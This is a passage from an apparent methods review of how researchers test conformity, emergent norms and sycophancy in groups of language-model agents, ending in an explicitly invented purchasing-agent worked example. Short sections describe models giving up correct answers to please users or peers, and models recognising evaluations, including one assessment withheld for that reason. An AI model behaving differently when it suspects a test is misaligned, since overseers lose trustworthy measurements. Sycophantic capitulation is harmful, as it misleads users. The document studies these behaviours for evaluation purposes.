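Anagnou and Salge apply their tests to the standard conformity experiment of Zhu and colleagues, where the possible norm is agreeing with the group. The model's answers move toward the group's, so there is a regularity. But the experiment fails the maintenance test, because the peers are scripted and can't react to the model's answer.

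The model conforms even though the prompt tells it to answer from its own knowledge. Anagnou and Salge suggest that it has an "emulated stake" inherited from training. People have reasons to care about agreeing with a group, such as their reputation, and a model trained on their writing may learn to act as though agreement mattered to it too. Human communities maintained the original behaviour by reacting to one another, but the models that now display it have never maintained it among themselves in this way. By contrast, an agent that has read "you gain 100 points for agreeing" has that stake only while the text is in its context.

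Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed less after further training to follow instructions. Anagnou and Salge cite this as evidence that conformity comes from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The finding is weak evidence that models have a stake in conforming, because a model without that further training may just be more inclined to continue a pattern in its prompt. The named ballots and performance reviews in Bito and colleagues' study provide better evidence, since models there responded to how others might react.

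Anagnou and Salge accept that training is a kind of social maintenance, because human raters reward the responses they prefer. But they point out that the developer supplies the stake and that the rewards stop once the model is in use. After that, the behaviour becomes a norm of the agents' own group only if other agents can affect something the model still acts as if it cares about.

### Agreeing on a name

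*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes an experiment in which the other agents do react. In each step of the naming game, a program paired two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of the same ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five rounds, including its partners' choices and its own score, and aimed to maximise its points. Nobody told the agents that they belonged to a larger group.

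The experiment used three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups agreed on a letter by about round 15 with every model except Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 and groups that chose from 26 letters also reached agreement. Groups settled on different letters in different runs, but they settled on some letters much more often than others.

This collective bias appeared even when individual agents had no measurable preference, so asking each agent for one choice, alone, would not have revealed it. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. The bias arose because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, an agent chose Q next only 45.1%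 of the time.

Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents that always used the letter the group had rejected. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the group's choice ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

Anagnou and Salge conclude that this is a norm, although it passes the different-outcomes test only weakly because of the collective bias. They base their verdict for the maintenance test on the experiment's design, in which matching affects both agents' scores. Nobody tested what happens without that effect. A tester could do so by continuing to show agents their partners' letters but giving everyone 100 points whether or not the letters matched. If groups still agreed on a letter, something other than the points would be maintaining the agreement.

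### Why the outcome can become fixed in larger groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a two-word version of the same game, using eleven word pairs and four models. An agent that remembers up to five rounds of this version can have only 1,365 different memories, so the researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. In smaller experiments, the simulations closely matched groups of live models.

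Interaction sometimes strengthened single agents' preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In almost every case, the favoured word won more often as groups grew, until every group that reached agreement chose it. This took two agents for one model and word pair, and about 10,000 for another.

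For very large groups, Flint and colleagues describe the game by

$$\frac{dx_c}{dt} = \sum_{a,b} P_c(a,b)\,x_a x_b - x_c$$

where $x_c$ is the share of agents with memory $c$, and $P_c(a,b)$ is the probability that an agent with memory $a$ has memory $c$ after meeting one with memory $b$. Agreement on either word is a state in which these shares stop changing. For some models and word pairs, both states are stable, so a large group that already used the less favoured word would keep using it. But large groups that start with empty memories never get there. Anagnou and Salge don't count an outcome that groups can't reach from similar starting conditions, so they classify agreement in these large groups as social scaffolding. The same agents, words and payoffs can therefore produce a norm in a small group but not in a large one.

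The number of runs also matters. For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% at four increasing group sizes. At the third size, the probability that 40 runs would all end on "African" is

$$0.981^{40} \approx 0.46$$

A tester with 40 runs would have almost a 50% chance of wrongly concluding that only one outcome was possible. Reporting the share of runs that reached each outcome is therefore more informative than a yes or no.

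### Following the majority without any reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the points. They gave each agent one of two opinions at random. A program then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that the opinions were random letters. The agents had no memory of earlier choices and no instruction to agree.

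In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\big]$$

where $m$ runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. The majority force $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the larger side. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random. Below $\beta = 1$ a group remains roughly divided, and above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size it quickly reaches full agreement. Between these values, one opinion leads but some agents keep choosing the other.

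For most models, $\beta$ fell as groups grew, so each model had a critical size beyond which full agreement became unlikely. The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested in the 2024 version of the study. De Marzo told Dolan that the strongest models stay coordinated in "groups of over a thousand", but the 2024 results support this only by extrapolation. De Marzo described majority-following as "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", since it involves no division of labour.

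These groups became uniform without payoffs, and either of the two arbitrary letters could win. But it isn't clear whether they would pass the maintenance test. If agents act as though agreement matters, they have a stake in it that others affect by changing their opinions, but they have no such stake if they only copy the most common letter in the prompt. Listing the same letters without saying that anyone had chosen them would help distinguish copying from acting as though agreement matters.

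### Separating the majority's pull from a preference

When both options are arbitrary letters, an agent that joins the majority probably has no preference of its own. On most real questions it does, and a group that ends up unanimous may have followed either its majority or a preference its members share. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, estimated the two separately for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, mostly in groups of 50. They added a preference $h$ to the earlier formula:

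$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\big\} \qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = 2\beta m + 2\beta h$$

The second equation is the same formula written in log-odds. Its first term is the pull of the majority, and its second is the preference. A tester estimates both by showing an agent lists with different splits between the opinions. The steepness of the resulting curve gives $\beta$, and its sideways shift gives $h$. At $h = 0.1$, for example, the agent is undecided when 45% of the group holds the opinion it prefers and 55% holds the other.

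The agent always sees the list when this preference is measured, so the preference isn't a baseline for how the agent answers alone. A tester should also ask for the agent's opinion without a list. If that answer differs from its answer to an evenly split list, the list has changed the preference.

Whether a group can get stuck on the opinion its members don't prefer depends on both quantities. For $\beta > 1$, it can do so only if the preference is weaker than

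$$h_c = \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 2$, this limit is about 0.27. If $h = 0.3$, the group always returns to the preferred opinion. If $h = 0.1$, the formula has a tipping point where about 60% of the group holds the opinion its members don't prefer. If more than that hold it, a big group moves to near-unanimous support for it.

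Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents behaved much like this when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Evenly split groups always settled on self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on it and others on self-identification. When 90% started with it, virtually all groups stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups always returned to renewable energy.

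The share of opinion pairs below the limit was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check these predictions, De Marzo and colleagues tested 20 pairs per model, starting with 95% of agents holding the opinion they didn't prefer. The limit correctly separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that returned to the preferred one.

The researchers also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. In one experiment, 35 of these agents moved a group of 50 to "biological sex classification", and the group stayed there after they were removed. In the energy example, even 225 couldn't produce a lasting change. De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" whenever it holds the opinion its members don't prefer. Their opinion pairs include pizza and pasta, so the term need not mean the group is doing harm.

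The formula also suggests why large groups have more predictable outcomes. Suppose that agents with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$ start with random opinions. The tipping point is roughly where 60% of agents hold the less preferred opinion. About 10% of groups of 50 will start at or above that level by chance, but only a few in a million groups of 500 will. Flint and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own game, that early chance differences matter less in larger groups.

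A large group of this kind has no norm under the different-outcomes test if it always starts from an even split, even though it would keep either opinion once a large enough majority held it. Anagnou and Salge's rule seems too strict here if groups in practice start with different majorities. A tester should therefore vary the starting majority over the range that the agents are likely to meet, and report that range.

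The majority's pull may depend on group size. For most models in the 2024 study, it weakened as groups grew, but for the three newer models checked in 2026, it stayed stable or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. The estimates also changed somewhat with the wording of the prompt, enough to move some opinion pairs across the limit.

### Agents that exchange reasons

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar model to groups whose members send one another arguments. Each group of 32 agents spent eight rounds discussing either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement. In every round, each agent stated its position and gave one reason for it. The prompt grouped the messages an agent received by whether they came from friendly or unfriendly connections.

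The model assumes that groups tend toward states with a low value of

$$E(s) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j J_{ij}s_i s_j - \sum_i g_i s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is agent $i$'s opinion (1 or −1), $J_{ij}$ is 1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for none, and $g_i$ is the agent's built-in preference. The value is low when friends agree, unfriendly agents disagree and everyone holds the opinion they prefer. The probability that an agent next holds opinion 1 is then

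$$P(s_i = 1) = \sigma\Big(\beta\sum_j J_{ij}s_j + g_i\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. This formula assumes that an unfriendly agent repels as strongly as a friendly one attracts. El and colleagues got much better predictions by fitting three separate effects, for a friendly tie ($\beta^+$), an unfriendly tie ($\beta^-$) and any connection at all ($\beta_0$):

$$P(s_i = 1) = \sigma\Big(\beta^+\sum_j J^+_{ij}s_j + \beta^-\sum_j J^-_{ij}s_j + \beta_0\sum_j |J_{ij}|s_j + g_i\Big)$$

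where $J^+$ contains only the friendly ties and $J^-$ only the unfriendly ones. The total weight of a friendly agent's opinion is $\beta^+ + \beta_0$, and that of an unfriendly agent's is $\beta_0 - \beta^-$:

| Model | Friendly, maths | Unfriendly, maths | Friendly, politics | Unfriendly, politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.03 | 0.18 | 3.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
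| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

Friendly agents had more influence in every case, but the models usually moved toward unfriendly agents' opinions too. Only GPT-4o-mini clearly moved away from them, and only on political statements. These models seem to move toward an opinion they read almost regardless of who holds it, much as they did in the tests where the text had no speaker.

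On new questions and networks, the three-effect model predicted agents' next opinions with 75% to 86% balanced accuracy, a score that gives equal weight to changed and unchanged opinions. A version that used only the agents' preferences scored 45% to 61%. But that version estimated preferences from descriptions of the agent and the question, so some of its errors may come from poor estimates instead of social influence. Starting from only the initial opinions, the three-effect model scored 61% to 77% over all eight rounds. It also worked for groups of 64 that mixed GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

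Agents' opinions generally became firmer over the rounds. El and colleagues explain this by varying the randomness in their fitted model. Opinions stay weak and divided when randomness is above a critical level, but the fitted groups were all below it, so small leads tended to grow. Groups usually became more accurate on maths, where correct agents had more influence than incorrect ones. Three of the four models drifted to the right on political statements.

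But these weights can't separate pressure to conform from persuasion, because the model doesn't include what the messages say. If correct agents gave better reasons, the effect of those reasons would be counted as social influence. A test in which agents exchanged the same positions without reasons would show how much the arguments contributed.

In a network, an agent's response can depend on how many contacts it has, as well as on the proportion of them that have acted. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked agents based on a small Mistral model whether to share political posts that some of their contacts had shared. When two of ten contacts had shared a post, the probability that the agent would share it was at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions that used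 only the proportion of contacts that had shared the post were wrong, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. A tester should therefore measure each agent's response with the number of contacts it will have, such as the six neighbours in Vaid's networks.

### Payoffs written by the experimenter

The naming game awards points for matching, so agreement may show little more than that models can follow an incentive. Anagnou and Salge accept that the game produces a norm but say it doesn't show which norms models would form from stakes of their own. Laboratory experiments on people often have fixed payoffs too, but Anagnou and Salge reply that we already know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models act as if they care about.

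In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that models may also recognise the game. They described it to 14 models, most of which identified it as a coordination game and said the best move after a match was to repeat it. The agents could therefore be reproducing published results from their training data.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that every model they questioned answered that it was playing against a single opponent. If each pair stuck to its first match, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would struggle to agree. A rule of repeating successful choices would also fail to explain how a committed minority overturns a letter that everyone is using successfully.

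A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that in a game with two letters, every agent repeats its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch. Two mismatched agents then swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter never changes and the group never agrees. Agents in the experiment followed this rule most of the time after their first round, so the agreement must have come from how they responded to longer histories. Recognising the game may still have shaped those responses, but an agent can't work out from that alone which letter the group will choose.

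Anagnou and Salge suggest looking for the stakes that models bring with them by comparing games that have explicit payoffs with matched tasks that leave the agent to judge what matters. For example, a company might ask its purchasing agent for a good deal without attaching a score, and the agent would have to weigh getting a good deal against helping the seller's agent. They would also compare models before and after fine-tuning to see at which stage a stake appeared. They would score what agents do, since an agent may apologise for breaking a norm and then break it again.

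### Whether the definition admits too much

The pricing algorithms seem to pass all three tests, although they are far simpler than language models. The agents in the original naming game, which follow only a few fixed rules, might pass too. Anagnou and Salge reply that a definition based on human psychology would miss any norms that machines produce in other ways. They want to detect a norm from behaviour first and then investigate what causes it, and they allow for extra criteria to distinguish kinds of norm.

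That is reasonable for a first screening, but a group can pass it without having a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, which people follow partly because they believe that others think they ought to. The naming game doesn't require such a belief. After a mismatch, the program deducts 50 points from each agent, so neither has to disapprove of the other's choice.

A stricter test would let agents give up some of their own points to penalise another agent. If they penalised agents that departed from the group's practice even when they lost no points from the departure, the practice would look more like a social norm than a convenient way to score points. Anagnou and Salge describe a partial version of this test, in which agents playing a game about giving could give up resources to punish others. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher with this option, while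 groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that they lost resources. But the agents had instructions to maximise their own resources, so they may have punished others to get them to give more.

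## Checking the scores, with a worked example

A score is reliable if it stays about the same when a tester repeats the measurement or changes something that shouldn't matter. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A conformity score can be reliable without being valid. For instance, a model that always copied the last letter in its prompt would get the same high score every time.

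### Rewording the prompt

The simplest way to check reliability is to reword the prompt and rerun the test. De Marzo and colleagues introduced their list of agents' opinions in five ways, for example as a survey or a group discussion. Their estimates of the majority's influence changed, but the curve kept its shape in all three models they checked. The finding that these models follow majorities is therefore more secure than any exact figure for how strongly they do so.

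Even a formatting instruction can affect how often a model gives in. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, in which a model gives up its answer to agree with a user. When the researchers moved the instruction to reply with a single letter out of the user's objection and into the original question, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often, on the 36 questions that both models answered correctly alone. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, but few testers would expect either change to affect a comparison of models.

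A rewording can also change the meaning by accident. An earlier benchmark, SycEval, found that models gave in more to objections raised before they answered than to those raised afterwards. However, the early objections always named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones didn't. When Gupta and colleagues named an answer in both, the difference reversed in three of five tests. In a test with peers, "your teammates chose the other vendor" names an answer and "your teammates disagree" doesn't, so they aren't two wordings of one condition.

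### Agreement between measures

Two tests of the same tendency should rank models similarly. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, checked this for two kinds of pushback from a user. Ten commercial models judged whether actions in short moral stories were wrong. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the judgement without giving an opinion. The researchers compared each response with a matched conversation that left out the pushback.

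The models ranked in a similar order across three strengths of opinion, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and across three polite challenges, with an average of 0.88. But the rankings for opinions and challenges were almost uncorrelated, with an average of −0.01. GPT-5 mini, for example, changed its judgement 38.1 percentage points more often after a fairly confident opinion but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge.

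Random error can lower a correlation, but not by this much. The usual correction is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If we use 0.82 and 0.88 as rough estimates of these, two measures of one tendency should still correlate at about 0.85. Opinions and challenges therefore seem to test different things, although researchers call both responses sycophancy.

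Measuring sycophancy is not a good substitute for measuring conformity to peers either. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two across 15 models and attributes both to a shared susceptibility. The sycophancy rate explained 31% of the variation in conformity, a correlation of 0.56. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.83, so the relationship could be weak or strong.

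This check applies only to measures meant to capture the same response. A public vote and a private answer may rank models differently because the models really do respond differently in public.

### Recognising a famous experiment

Descriptions of Asch's experiment are common in the text used to train models, so a model may simply reproduce the result described there. An August 2026 preprint reports a test of this using the disguised design mentioned earlier. Only half the prompts named the Asch conformity experiment, but in all of them five scripted participants gave the same wrong answer.

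GPT-OSS-120B never conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% of trials with invented symbols. Two Llama models conformed in less than 1% of trials throughout. Each figure comes from about 120 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 3% even where the measured rate is zero.

The label may have worked as a hint, since the phrase "conformity experiment" suggests what a participant is expected to do. Giving the task the name of a different experiment would test this, but the experimenters haven't yet done so. Another version, whose prompt named the experiment and also described the model as valuing group harmony, provides better evidence of memorisation. In that version, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with symbols.

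These results don't show that all conformity depends on recognising Asch's experiment. The line task is easy, and the models had little reason to doubt their answers. Hu and Qu never mentioned an experiment in their prompts, yet numbered people led small models to abandon more than half of their correct answers.

### Knowing that it is a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested without recognising the experiment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores also depended on the choice of question, and using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

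This shows that models can identify a test when asked, but not that they notice one unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which changing models' internal awareness of a test altered their behaviour on safety tasks, in directions that varied between models. It also cites a study in which inserting statements about being tested into open-weight models' written reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on their answers. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

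When comparing secret and named votes, an agent's suspicion that it is being tested does the most damage if it differs between the two. If the agent is equally suspicious of both, suspicion alone can't explain why it conforms more in one, although the size of the effect may still not carry over to real work. A tester can show the model each version in a separate conversation and ask how likely that version is to be a test. If the model rates the named vote as more likely to be a test, the tester should revise the prompts until the ratings match.

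### Repeated runs are not separate people

A tester can put the same question to a model hundreds of times under identical conditions, which is impossible with a person. The repeated answers give a good estimate of how one model responds to one prompt.

But 100 runs of a model are not like 100 people, who differ in their knowledge and experience. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating runs as separate participants inflates the effective sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. If each question has $m$ runs, the effective number of trials for a claim about questions of that kind is roughly

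$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the total number of runs and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same question. Suppose a tester runs ten questions 20 times each and $\rho$ is 0.5. The 200 runs are then worth only about 19 independent trials.

Hu and Qu ran 6,860 trials per condition and found that the expert panel raised harmful revision by 12.9 points over the speaker-free floor. If those trials were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11.4 to 14.4. When they instead analysed the 42 combinations of model and dataset as units, they estimated an increase of 16.1 points, with an interval from 8.7 to 23.5, which is about five times as wide.

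*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of replies. A claim about language models in general also needs many models, and several versions from one developer may not be fully independent.

### Why explanations are poor evidence of influence

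Asking agents why they changed their answers may not replace this work, because even people are poor judges of what influenced them. In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy at home. On a scale of 1 to 4, people rated other people's efforts as their least important reason for saving energy (2.93), below saving money (3.07), benefiting society (3.17) and protecting the environment (3.41). Yet their own reported efforts correlated most strongly with how often they thought their neighbours tried to save energy (0.45), and hardly at all with how much money they thought they could save (0.03).

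That correlation doesn't prove that neighbours influenced them, because people who save energy may assume that others do too. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in San Marcos, California, where they hung messages on people's doors and read their electricity meters. Three groups of households each read about a different reason to save energy, which was saving money, protecting the environment or benefiting society. A fourth group received only advice on saving energy, and a fifth read about what their neighbours did, for example that 77% of residents often used fans instead of air conditioning.

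Households that received the message about neighbours rated it 1.76 out of 4 for how much it motivated them, the lowest rating of the five messages. But during the month of the campaign, they used an average of 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 14.17 for the other groups combined, after adjusting for earlier use. The difference was no longer significant a month later. The message's rating was clearly lower than only that of the environmental message, but the ratings still would not have identified the message that worked best.

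Language models' explanations are no more helpful. Hu and Qu asked models to justify their harmful revisions. The explanations cited only the content of the question in 86.3% of cases where numbered people had given the wrong answer, and in 76.4% of cases where the expert panel had. Leaving out the speakers may sometimes have been accurate, since many of the same revisions would have happened without them, but the explanations don't show which ones. To measure influence, a tester has to change what the group does and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

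### When a comparison with human rates is fair

Soffer and colleagues compare their models' average conformity rate of 13.3% with about 32% for people in Asch's early experiments. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the researchers scored only questions that a model had answered correctly alone, and Asch's subjects could easily judge the lines correctly. But only one of the nine tasks involved lines, drawn as rows of equals signs. The others were mostly exam questions and logic puzzles. Asch's subjects also heard people in the same room give their answers, while the models read the answers as a list of letters.

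The averages also hide different kinds of variation. Asch's figure combines people who never conformed with others who nearly always did. Among the 12 models, Llama-3.2-3B conformed in 40.8% of trials, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Without Llama-3.2-3B, the average would be about 10.8%.

For a fair comparison of rates, people and models should answer the same questions in the same format, see the same replies from peers and be told the same thing about who will see their answers. Both should also be nearly always right when alone. The tester should then compare both the averages and how much individual people and individual models vary.

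People and models have different baseline rates of conformity, so it is safer to compare how they respond to a change than to compare their rates. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which people's conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to their own group. The models' average rose from 13.3% to 16.7%. Shared membership therefore multiplied the odds of conforming by about 2.9 for people and 1.3 for models. The effect was smaller in the models even after allowing for their lower starting point, although the tasks differed.

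### An invented example with a purchasing agent

All the numbers in this example are invented. A purchasing agent chooses between two vendors that offer the same price, quality and delivery. The tester records the agent's choice when it is alone, then asks again in one of four conditions. In three of them, the prompt recommends the vendor the agent didn't choose, using the same number of lines each time. The tester randomly assigns 800 different purchases to the conditions, 200 to each, and runs each purchase once.

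| Condition | Switched to the group's vendor | Increase over the row above, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked again, with no recommendation | 16 of 200 (8%) | | |
| Recommendation with no speaker | 60 of 200 (30%) | 22 | 15 to 29 |
| Recommendation from peers, secret vote | 76 of 200 (38%) | 8 | −1 to 17 |
| Recommendation from peers, named vote | 100 of 200 (50%) | 12 | 2 to 22 |

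The intervals come from

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the switch rates in the two conditions and $n$ is the number of trials in each. For the peer increment, this gives

$$0.08 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{200}} = 0.08 \pm 0.093$$

The bare recommendation clearly had an effect, so a tester who reported only the last row would attribute too much to the group.

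The evidence that peers raise the switch rate in a secret vote is weak. The interval includes zero, but it also includes an increase of 17 points, so the result doesn't show that peers have no influence. The named vote raised the switch rate, and this result remains significant after the Holm correction for three comparisons. Its p-value, the second smallest, is about 0.015, below the required 0.025.

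The increments from the audience and the peers' recommendation differ by only 4 points, and the interval for that difference runs from about −12 to 20, so we can't conclude that the audience matters more.

### How many trials the peer increment needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase from 30% to 38%, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.38 \times 0.62)}{0.08^2} \approx 546$$

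trials in each condition. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 sets the 80% power. These must be 546 different purchases. Running each of the original 200 about three times would not be enough if the agent tends to repeat its choice on the same purchase.

Pairing can reduce this number. The tester puts the same purchases through both conditions, in separate conversations, and compares the two results for each purchase. Suppose $b$ purchases switch only with peers and $c$ switch only without a speaker. The interval is then

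$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is now the number of purchases. How much this helps depends on whether the same purchases tend to switch in both conditions:

| Switched in both | Only with peers ($b$) | Only without a speaker ($c$) | Increment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 | 10 | 8 points | 2 to 14 |
| 26 | 50 | 34 | 8 points | −1 to 17 |

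Both rows keep the earlier totals of 76 switches with peers and 60 without a speaker. In the first row, the two conditions mostly affect the same purchases, so the differences between purchases largely cancel out and about 213 purchases would be enough for 80% power. In the second row, pairing hardly helps. The tester should choose the paired analysis before seeing the results, and can't apply it to the original 800 purchases because each appeared in only one condition.

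### Following the 100 agents that switched

The tester now follows the 100 agents, all runs of one model, that switched in the named vote. When the tester asks them in private, with the discussion still in view, 60 return to their own choice. When all 100 can order from either vendor, 70 still buy from the vendor the group chose.

The public vote therefore overstates how many agents have accepted the group's choice. But the audience can't account for all 60 agents that returned to their first choice, because the named vote produced only about 24 more switches than the secret vote. Some may have gone back just because the tester asked again. The tester should put the same private question to agents that switched after the recommendation with no speaker. If half of those return too, much of the 60% return rate has little to do with the named vote.

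The two totals also leave open how private answers and purchases combine. Since 60 agents returned to their own choice and 70 bought from the group's vendor, at least 30 must have done both:

| Private answer | Purchase | Fewest agents | Most agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice | Own choice | 0 | 30 |
| Own choice | Group's vendor | 30 | 60 |
| Group's vendor | Own choice | 0 | 30 |
| Group's vendor | Group's vendor | 10 | 40 |

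At least 30 agents therefore acted against their private answers, so a tester who relied on those answers would have predicted their purchases wrongly. To find the actual numbers, the tester has to record each agent's private answer with its purchase.

The 70 purchases don't yet measure behavioural conformity, because they have no baseline. The tester also needs purchase data from the other three conditions and from the 100 agents that didn't switch in the named vote. The agents may have bought from the group's vendor to stay consistent with their own votes, or because they took the vote as a decision they had to carry out. Telling half the agents that the vote is only advisory would test the second explanation.

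If the result also holds under other wordings, the tester could report that, for this model and this kind of purchase, naming the votes made the agent more likely to choose the group's vendor. This can be called normative influence in the behavioural sense, provided that naming the votes didn't also make the peers seem better informed or the task seem more like a test. The result doesn't show that the agent wanted approval. Because the peers were scripted, it also doesn't show that a group of such agents would develop its own norm. The 50% found here isn't directly comparable with Asch's 36.8%, because the agent was choosing between equally good vendors, while Asch's subjects could see that the group was wrong.
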